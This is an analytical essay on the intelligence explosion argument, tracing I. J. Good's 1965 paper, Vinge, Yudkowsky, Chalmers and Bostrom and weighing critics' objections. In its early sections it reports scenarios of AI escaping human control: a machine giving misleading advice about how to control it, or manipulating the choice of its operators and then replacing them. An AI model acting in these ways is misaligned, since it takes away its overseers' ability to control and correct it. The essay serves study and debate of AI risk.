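The second is the step from a machine of ordinary human ability to an ultraintelligent one. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, then it was fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. In 1962 he had supposed that a difference of a small percentage was enough to get from a baby to a baby Newton. Good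 calculated neither figure, and both reflect his belief that ability rises steeply with the size of the brain or machine. He applied the same belief to animals, wondering whether some whales might be ultraintelligent after he read that a whale's brain has about three times as many nerve cells as a human's.

Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain a vast artificial neural network, because the brain works with an enormous number of parts at once and he doubted that a conventional computer could match its recall. The network would learn from rewards and punishments, as a child does, by changing the strength of the connections between its artificial nerve cells. Each time the network used a connection successfully, the connection would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and if it lay unused for some time, a small chance of becoming one step weaker.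 Good thought designers would not need to solve every problem about the meaning of language first, because the network might learn meanings for itself.

I. J. Good was right about the general design. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections, although they use different rules from the ones he proposed. He was wrong about much of the hardware, in which he hoped to link the artificial cells with tiny radio transmitters. But his good guess about the design is not evidence that intelligent machines will set off an intelligence explosion.

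I. J. Good considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and in 1962 he had guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". No one built one that century, but he could still be right about what follows once such a machine exists.

### The proviso and the reversal

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the paragraph almost always leave out this condition, along with the paper's opening sentence. One collection of Good's quotations puts a full stop just before the proviso. Good himself was the first to omit it, in the conclusions of the same paper, where he repeated that the machine would be the last invention that man need make.

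The condition is strange because Good expected the machine to explain how to control it, rather than people working it out beforehand. People would therefore have to trust its advice before they could control it, and a machine that wanted to escape would have reason to give bad advice. He was still attracted to this approach in 1982, when he suggested that we might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems that stand in the way of building an ethical one.

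Good saw some of the difficulty himself. In a 1970 paper, which Muehlhauser quotes, he considered the proposal that people stay ready to switch off the machine's power. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest that they be well paid, and choose older men who did not fear for their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. He concluded that we must watch the machines' motivation, as we do with politicians, and he called for an association to study the subject.

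In 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, Good wrote a short biography of himself in the third person. Nobody read it aloud, but his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good recalled his sentence about the survival of man, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he "now suspects" that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

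Barrat, who had taken Good for an optimist, presents this as a surprising change of heart. It does contrast with the opening of the 1965 paper, but Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959 and mentioned in the 1965 paper that humans might become redundant. His view of rivalry between nations changed more. In 1962 he imagined that if America and Russia each built such a machine, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join into one. He wanted the United Nations to control it.

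### What later readers added

Many restatements of Good's argument add things he did not write. The website History of Information credits his paper with originating the concept of the technological singularity, but he never used that term. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that he proposed that machines would become smart enough to make themselves smarter. But in the 1965 paper, the machine mainly designs other machines, and it improves itself if it refuses to design them.

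That change affects what the machine might want. A machine that improves itself survives in some form, but one that designs a better machine may be making its own replacement, like F-1 in Campbell's story. Good raised this problem in his story of the reluctant machine, and readers overlook it when they speak only of machines making themselves smarter.

Readers also raised the level that the machine eventually reaches. Good compared his machine with any individual human, while Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. This is a much stronger prediction, because a machine could outdo each of us separately and still fall short of what billions of people achieve together. The words "fairly rapidly" are also an addition, since Good's 1965 paper gave no speed for the explosion.

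The cognitive scientist Marvin Minsky moved the focus to self-improvement in 1966. He predicted in *Scientific American* that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs could genuinely improve themselves, and that a machine would also improve its model of itself. He did not know how close that threshold was. In 1985 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff tried to work out a timetable. He imagined a community of artificial researchers that grows as computing gets cheaper and, in turn, makes computing cheaper still. His equations reached infinity at a finite date, which he called the "infinity point". He took this to mean that the equations would break down near that date.

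Vernor Vinge supplied the name "singularity" in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in 1983. He wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a kind of singularity, which he compared to the centre of a black hole, where no outside observer can see. The comparison is about what humans can predict, and Good's argument did not depend on it. Butler's scholar had made a similar point about a mind too foreign for us to imagine.

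Vinge developed the idea in his 1993 essay. He quoted Good's paragraph, including its proviso, but complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of thinking by a dog would add up to any human insight.

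Vinge thought the event was close to inevitable, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that laws against it only ensure that someone else makes it first. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he expected hardware progress to level off early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware.

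### From a mailing list to governments

In the 1990s people discussed the idea mostly on the internet. The extropians, a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, started a mailing list in 1991. Muehlhauser credits the list's hundreds of discussions with many ideas that Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public.

Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, wrote an engineering specification for the self-improving machine in 2001. His "seed AI" was a program designed from the start to understand and modify itself, and to get better at both as it did so. Good's 1965 argument starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human at everything. A seed AI could start well below the human level, so the explosion might carry it through the human range and beyond. This makes the prediction more alarming, because the explosion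 would begin before anyone had built an ultraintelligent machine.

In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to bring about a self-improving machine sooner. He soon came to fear that such a machine would be dangerous unless its makers took great care over its goals. By the time Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote their overview, the institute's stated purpose was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

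Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a large readership in 2014. Sam Altman recommended the book in a blog post in February 2015, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI later that year.

OpenAI then adopted this vocabulary. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), the company said that an AI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team because it believed superintelligence might arrive within the decade. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and use it to work out how to control more capable systems. This resembled Good's proviso that the machine tell us how to keep it under control, except that the advice would come from a less capable machine.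 OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

By 2025 company heads were writing as if the process had begun. That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and described researchers' use of AI in their work as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he acknowledged that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. In July Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now, and that superintelligence was in sight. Both men's companies profit if investors and recruits believe such claims, so the statements are better evidence of how far the vocabulary had spread than of what the machines could do.

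Governments adopted the vocabulary more selectively. In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could completely lose control of AI, through the kind sometimes called "super intelligence". A year later the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, which it described as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. This is close to Good's 1965 definition. Neither statement relies on the idea of machines that build machines. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to that idea, because its preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible risks.

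In 2026, Chan and colleagues called on governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. In their account, AI that could take over AI research would be enough to start one, and an ultraintelligent machine was no longer required.

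## The case for an intelligence explosion

Good had not shown that improvements would keep coming once machines began to design machines. Later defenders tried to explain why they would, starting from the idea that the human level is an arbitrary place for progress to stop.

### The village idiot and Einstein

In lectures on the subject, Yudkowsky often drew two versions of the scale of intelligence, which he describes in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences. The first shows intelligence as people meet it in everyday life, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. In the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the rest of the line is empty.

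If the second drawing is right, a machine whose intelligence rises at a steady rate will cross the human range quickly, and people will have little time to get used to machines of roughly their own ability. The machine will also have plenty of room to improve beyond Einstein's level.

Yudkowsky bases his argument for the second drawing on brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor, like tweaks to an engine. He thinks the village idiot's brain differs far more from a chimpanzee's than from Einstein's. Bostrom agreed in *Superintelligence*, writing that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*).

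The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, one of Yudkowsky's childhood heroes, saw the second drawing at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, and he attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had come across the "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet, when he was twelve, and he expected to find something like that on the right. He admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His reply explains why the drawing seemed natural to him, but it is not evidence that the drawing is correct.

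Both men could be right, because they may have had different distances in mind. Einstein and the village idiot are close in anatomy, although Yudkowsky's list of brain parts proves little, since a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum. They are far apart in achievement, and if the test is discovering general relativity, the village idiot does no better than a chimpanzee. A forecast about AI depends on how long engineers need to get a machine from one level to the other, which neither anatomy nor achievement measures. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the gap, though he pointed out that it took up about five years, less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history.

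### Chalmers's three premises

The scale of intelligence could extend far above Einstein without anything ever occupying that range. Chalmers set out three premises that someone has to accept to expect that something will, and called them equivalence, extension and amplification. Each is qualified with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

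The equivalence premise is that, within centuries, people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Chalmers gives two arguments for it. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. He allows that evolution may have needed enormous luck. He sets aside whether such a machine would be conscious or really understand anything, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

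The extension premise is that AI will lead to AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, within decades. Whether this happens depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Programs and learning algorithms nearly always leave room for improvement. Simulating a brain is different, because a more faithful copy is still only as intelligent as the original. So the simulation argument for the equivalence premise does not directly support the extension premise. Chalmers acknowledges this and replies that simulated researchers on fast hardware would help to find an extendible method.

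The argument uses the amplification premise to get from AI+ to AI++, which is as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose AI₁ can build an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, AI₂ can build an AI₃ in the same way, and so on. Then the series will eventually reach AI++.

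That requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the 49th generation will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the human who started the series. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than that human, even though each one builds a better machine.

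Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is that small differences in design ability among humans seem to have large effects. In his example, Turing designs a computer and an average person designs "nothing of importance". This fits well with Yudkowsky's second drawing, because if Turing's brain was almost the same as anyone else's, a tiny improvement in the brain produced hugely better designs. But Turing designed computers, and the thesis is about designing minds, which no human had done. The example also doesn't show that a machine much better than Turing would find the next improvement as easily.

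Chalmers made the thesis more exact in a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a notion of intelligence. In this version, a capacity G, such as programming ability, amplifies itself, and a capacity H that people care about increases with it. He defines a system's G′ as the highest G of any system it can build. If humans have a G of 100 and can build a machine with a G of at most 110, their G′ is 110. He requires that whenever one system has more G than another, its G′ is larger by at least the same ratio, so the machine with 110 can build one with 121. For H, he requires only that for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system in the series exceeds that level of H. This condition depends only on which levels of H are higher than others, so H needs only a ranking.

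Some capacities may not rise with programming ability. Chalmers gives the capacity to be happy as an example, but adds that programming ability might still correlate with the ability to create happy systems. He considers it an open question how far different capacities correlate.

He also thinks a lack of motivation is more likely to prevent an explosion than a failure of proportionality or correlation. People may decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ may work out that creating a successor is against its interests. When he discussed this at West Point, the American military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI+, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

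### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the proportionality thesis as a question about return on investment, asking how much better an AI gets at thinking when it works on improving its own thinking.

He illustrates the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces in the next round. While k was below 1, the neutron level in Fermi's pile rose and then levelled off each time his team pulled a control rod out a little. When k reached 1.0006, the level kept climbing and doubled every two minutes.

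Suppose each unit of improvement enables an AI to find k more units. An initial unit therefore leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. The total is 2 units if k is 0.5 and 10 units if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

The length of each round also matters. A small share of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came out after a delay, and k was above 1 only because of them. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI would choose improvements that bring quick gains, such as rewriting its own code, over slow ones such as building chip factories. A gain of 0.1 per cent an hour, reinvested every hour, multiplies the starting amount about 6,300 times in a year, which is far more than a hundredfold gain that takes a year.

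Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. One argument for this is that each gain might be only the logarithm of the work put in. With 100 units, the AI gains 4.61. If it adds those to the original 100 and tries again, it gets 4.650, and then 4.651, so reinvesting the gains adds almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI makes the whole economy grow faster, and no single system gets far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would come to double every month to every year. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 even for quick improvements, and one AI may get far ahead of everyone else.

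He expects an explosion partly because of how human ancestors evolved, and partly because people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in almost everything except their own brains. They have not been able to enlarge their brains, speed up their nerve cells or rewrite the brain's basic methods, but an AI could do the equivalent. He also thinks human brains leave much room for improvement, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads despite having trillions of neural connections.

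These arguments make a ceiling just above the human level look unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about the size of k. Humans' poor arithmetic, which pocket calculators already surpass, shows that better designs are possible, but not how hard they are to find. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has a strong grasp of how difficult it is to improve a general AI, so he presented his paper as an open problem and asked each side to write down its growth curves and say what evidence would refute them.

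In the same paper he argues that Good demanded too much of the first machine. Natural selection cannot write a paper on computer science, yet it produced humans, so a process can create intelligence without surpassing anybody at intellectual work. He thinks a machine like von Neumann, running at high speed and in many copies, would surely be able to start an explosion if one is possible, but he guesses that a much less capable machine would be enough. That machine could be excellent at computer science and poor at charming people.

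Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, the ability to bring about outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, using little computation, in many different areas. We could try to measure this by the fraction of available options that are as good as the one chosen, such as one chess move in a thousand. But to compare programs across chess, engineering and persuasion, we would have to decide how much each area counts, so this measure also faces the problem of weights. Yudkowsky doubts that the definition suits the study of an explosion. He suggests starting from a rough idea of the "smartish stuff coming out of brains", much as early scientists could ask why fire is hot before they knew what fire was.

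### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom put the same question into an equation, which a guide to his book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R, where optimisation power, O, is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance, R, is how hard the system is to improve. If people supply a constant effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence rises in a straight line. Bostrom expects a "crossover", after which the system itself supplies most of the effort. If the system supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence, so that O = cI for some constant c, and recalcitrance is still constant, intelligence grows exponentially, as I(t) = I₀e^(ct/R). If recalcitrance falls at the same time, growth is faster still.

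Bostrom calls the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence a slow takeoff if it lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one if it lasts months or years, and a fast one if it lasts minutes to days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. He expects optimisation power, the effort applied to improving the AI, to grow because AI near the human level will attract money and talent, and later because the AI will contribute to its own improvement. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, may fall because a single missing insight could make everything else work, because a project can buy far more hardware, and because an AI that has learned to read can absorb the internet's content.

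*Superintelligence 6*, written for a reading group in 2014, breaks this argument into ten steps and finds it weak. It argues that developers will probably have used cheap hardware and the internet's text long before their AI reaches human level, so those gains won't be left by then. This objection has held up well, because language models learned from much of the internet's text while they were still poor reasoners.

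The guide also suggests that crossover could be a long way off. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching. This saves them only 0.05 per cent of their time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. The loop becomes powerful only when a product does most of the work that goes into making it. AI that can do research fits this description much better than a search engine, but the example shows why a tool can improve its makers' work for years without causing an explosion.

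Another problem is that recalcitrance depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In the exponential case, recalcitrance is constant on the original scale. On a logarithmic scale, it doubles whenever the original score doubles, so each equal step takes more effort than the one before. The claim that AI is getting no harder to improve can therefore be true on one scale and false on the other.

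*Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a simulated brain that runs at 10,000 times human speed and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at work they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks beyond humans in practice, as much of what we do is beyond other animals.

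Speed and group size have obvious units. One machine can be ten times as fast as another, and one group can have ten times as many members as another. *Superintelligence 5* notes that nobody knows how to multiply quality by ten, yet the long empty stretch in Yudkowsky's drawing seems to represent quality. Bostrom answers that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". If so, defenders could argue for an explosion in speed or numbers, which they can measure, and expect quality to follow, but it will follow only if human-level minds, given enough speed or numbers, can discover how to make a better mind.

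Chalmers treats speed separately for this reason. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of research. Once human-level machines do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, by which time speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Only speed increases in this calculation, so Chalmers also assumes that each new machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last.

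### What defenders now concede

In 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI. In its online supplement, they answer "No" to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, where "scalar" means measurable by a single number. They accept that more hardware may not always produce smarter AI, that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks and plateaus.

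They deny that any of this will stop AI near the human level. They reply that animal intelligence can't be reduced to a single number either, yet there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

This affects the diagram more than the argument. Yudkowsky can no longer read the line as a measure of intelligence, but his 2013 paper already worked with a rough idea of intelligence and a machine of uneven abilities. The reply is also only that the gap "could still open". That answers someone who thinks the lack of a single scale rules out superintelligence, but it gives no reason to expect the gap to open soon, or as a result of machines improving machines.

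### The argument with dominance alone

Much of the case survives if we stop treating intelligence as a quantity and ask only whether one mind dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Chalmers's equivalence premise becomes the claim that people will build a machine that dominates an average human. His extension premise becomes the claim that a machine will beat the best human at everything. Neither claim depends on how much better the machine is. Both are harder to satisfy than the originals, because a machine that is weak in one area fails them, but self-improvement can start before either is satisfied. It needs a machine that is better than its makers at AI research, even if it is worse at other things.

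The gap that worries Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't require a common scale either, because it depends only on the abilities that determine who holds power.

Dominance is not enough for the amplification premise. Suppose that each machine in a series beats the one before it on every test, and that the scores on each test run 80, 85, 87.5, 88.75, with each gain half the size of the last. The series never ends and every machine dominates all its predecessors, but no machine scores 90. If a machine needs 90 to leave humans far behind, superintelligence never arrives. Chalmers rules out such a series with the proportionality thesis, which compares ratios. Yudkowsky's k and Bostrom's recalcitrance serve the same purpose in their versions of the argument, and also require a quantity.

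Defenders could try to do without a scale of intelligence by naming a specific ability that the series of machines will reach, such as designing a safe and effective new drug in an afternoon. But they would still have to explain why the series gets that far, which means weighing how much each generation helps against how much harder the next improvement is.

The argument can also be made about a quantity other than intelligence. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. We can test a claim like this by measuring the number of researchers, the computing power they use and the years that a given advance takes. As with the definition that Chan and colleagues use, we don't need to know how far apart Einstein and a mouse are on a scale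 of intelligence. People who reject the single scale can therefore accept this version of the argument, but the objection that each advance will demand ever more research applies to it just as strongly.

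## The case that self-improvement fades

Critics who argue that each advance will require more and more research doubt that machines will improve themselves faster and faster. Many of them still accept that minds can be more or less intelligent, and expect AI to keep improving. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, for example, Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, though he thought people might have to do much of the programming themselves.

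### What has to keep growing

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI will come close to human intelligence. He argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion must still show that AI's intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate through several factors of ten. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. If intelligence doubles every two years, the same increase takes 20 years, which is still much slower than most advocates expect. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

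Growth of this kind can happen for a time and then stop. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues modelled world population with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad concludes that the burden of proof lies with the defenders. He calls their claim extraordinary, meaning improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose someone gives an explosion a 1 per cent chance, then finds evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as it is otherwise. Their estimate should rise to about 9 per cent, whereas the same evidence should raise an estimate of 20 per cent to about 71 per cent.

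The objection therefore has little force against people who don't share his starting point. One reason not to share it is his own figure of a 33-million-fold growth in transistors, which shows that long runs of exponential growth do happen in computing. More modest predictions also need less evidence. Chan and colleagues describe years of progress compressed into months, which need not make anything a thousand times more intelligent. Thorstad does not say that an explosion is physically impossible, and he thinks weaker claims about AI and economic growth deserve serious consideration.

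### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but later ones can take days. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty US drug approvals in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

His best evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They define research productivity as the yearly percentage growth in some result divided by the effective number of researchers, which they estimate by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law) while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. The factor depends on whose spending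 is counted. The lowest estimate is 8, and counting Intel alone gives 347, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had declined in almost every area they studied. For the American economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. But cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive after that.

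"Harder" here means that the same percentage gain takes more work. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* commentary on their work calls it odd to take exponential growth as the baseline, since each doubling adds far more transistors than the one before. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number added each year per researcher was more than 150,000 times as high in 2014 as in 1971.

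This complicates Thorstad's reply to Bostrom, who had suggested that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might fall as fast as the system's ability rises. Bostrom supposed that a roughly constant effort had doubled computers' capacity every 18 months. Thorstad correctly answers that the effort was not constant, but its 18-fold rise is tiny beside the three-million-fold gain in capacity. If intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, the effort needed for each unit of it fell greatly, though not quite as quickly as Bostrom supposed. Each unit came to need 18 times as much effort if intelligence instead rises by one unit with each doubling.

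Thorstad's view is closer to the second description. He cites a 2022 survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The chess and Go results are measured in Elo ratings, which are already logarithmic, so the other three give him better support.

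#### More researchers for harder problems

Progress can speed up even while ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. People take decades to raise and train, but companies could copy AI researchers as fast as they could find computers to run them. Whether progress speeds up also depends on how fast difficulty rises, which Bloom and colleagues estimate for each field. For chips, each doubling of density makes the next one about 15 per cent harder. If each doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers, and the first took two years, the second would take about 14 months and the third about eight.

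For the American economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity makes the next about ten times as hard. If the number of researchers again doubled each time, and the first doubling took two years, the second would take more than ten years and the third more than fifty. Both calculations favor the defenders because they assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, though some may duplicate one another's work.

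Thorstad replies that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, no matter who is working on it, and that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement. But growth in the number of researchers compounds too. Rising difficulty slows an explosion, but prevents one only if difficulty grows faster than research effort. Whether it does has to be measured for AI research itself.

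Chalmers expected the gains to grow, writing that a 10 per cent increase in the relevant capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to an increase of well over 10 per cent in the next generation. Thorstad objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, in which case the example doesn't even show that intelligence and design ability rise together.

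Walsh raises the possibility that each gain will be half the last, which would put a ceiling on the total. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose terms keep shrinking while the total grows without limit. He is right that shrinking gains need not lead to a ceiling. But an intelligence explosion also requires the gains to be large and quick, and this sum grows slowly. It first passes 10 at its 12,367th term, which would take almost 240 years to reach at one improvement a week.

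### Steps that nobody can hurry

If a job takes ten hours and a machine does nine hours of the work instantly, the job still takes one hour. Thorstad borrows this kind of arithmetic from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues to argue that self-improvement will hit bottlenecks. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and he doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

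*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes the same argument about experiments. In Luuk's simulations, agents search for improvements by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses to test, but each test takes the same time for every agent. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time to finish when a test took one unit, and 902 when a test took 100. Luuk assumed that intelligence cannot shorten a test, so the simulations illustrate the bottleneck but are not independent evidence for it. In practice, a clever enough researcher might find a quicker experiment or learn the answer from existing data. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work.

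Bottlenecks would make an explosion slower than one would expect from the number of AI researchers, but the arithmetic doesn't support Thorstad's conclusion that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt one. In the ten-hour example, work still goes ten times as fast. At that rate, a decade of AI progress would take one year, which would count as an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition. To stop progress altogether, a bottleneck would have to get worse as the machines improved or block an essential step.

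### Getting better at getting better

Adding memory to a computer improves it but does not make it better at improving itself. Yampolskiy drew this distinction in an earlier paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), where he wrote that a recursively self-improving system must get "better at getting better".

Walsh thinks that believers in the singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. By 2016 deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had greatly improved speech recognition. But better speech recognition had not improved deep learning, and every improvement in its algorithms had taken people hard work. He found the same pattern in humans, who learn a particular task much more easily than they learn to learn. Performance on IQ tests, before testers reset the average to 100, has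 risen only slowly over the past century.

Yampolskiy replies, much as Good argued, that a superintelligence would also be superior at AI research, and so would improve its successors if improvement is possible. He calls this objection probably the strongest of Walsh's, because that possibility remains speculative. It is a good objection to the idea that a speech recogniser will set off an explosion, but a much weaker one when the machine's task is AI research.

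The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related point in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang was examining the fear that programs could keep designing better versions of themselves forever. He compared such programs with compilers that compile themselves. A compiler translates human-written source code into instructions a computer can run, and an optimising compiler looks for instructions that run faster.

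Suppose a programmer writes the source code for an excellent optimising compiler but has only a poor compiler to translate it. The resulting compiler will produce fast programs but run slowly itself. If it compiles its own source code, the new version will also run fast. Compiling the code a third time will change nothing, because the source code and the rules for translating it are the same as before. Somebody would have to write a better compiler to improve it further.

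Chiang's comparison shows that a program can improve itself and quickly run out of improvements to make. But defenders of the explosion imagine an AI that can do the programmer's work, which a compiler cannot do. Whether such an AI would keep finding better designs depends again on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Walsh also doubts that speed is enough. He adapts Vinge's example of a dog and says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy suggests that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decently, though he admits that nobody can test this. A better reply is that the machine need not start with a mind like a dog's. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, note that it might be possible to simulate a human brain, and cite Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times as fast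 as a person. At that speed, it would do more than a thousand years of human mental work in a day. Walsh could still answer that people also need years of experience, which faster thinking may not supply.

Walsh is more convincing when he asks why the tipping point should be at the human level, and whether that means the average human or the cleverest who ever lived. Yampolskiy appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, on which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever any computer can. But so can a cheap home computer with unlimited memory, so this ability does not single out human intelligence as the threshold. Walsh accepts that there may be a tipping point at some other level, so an explosion remains possible, but we don't know what level of intelligence would start it.

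### Limits of physics, computation and data

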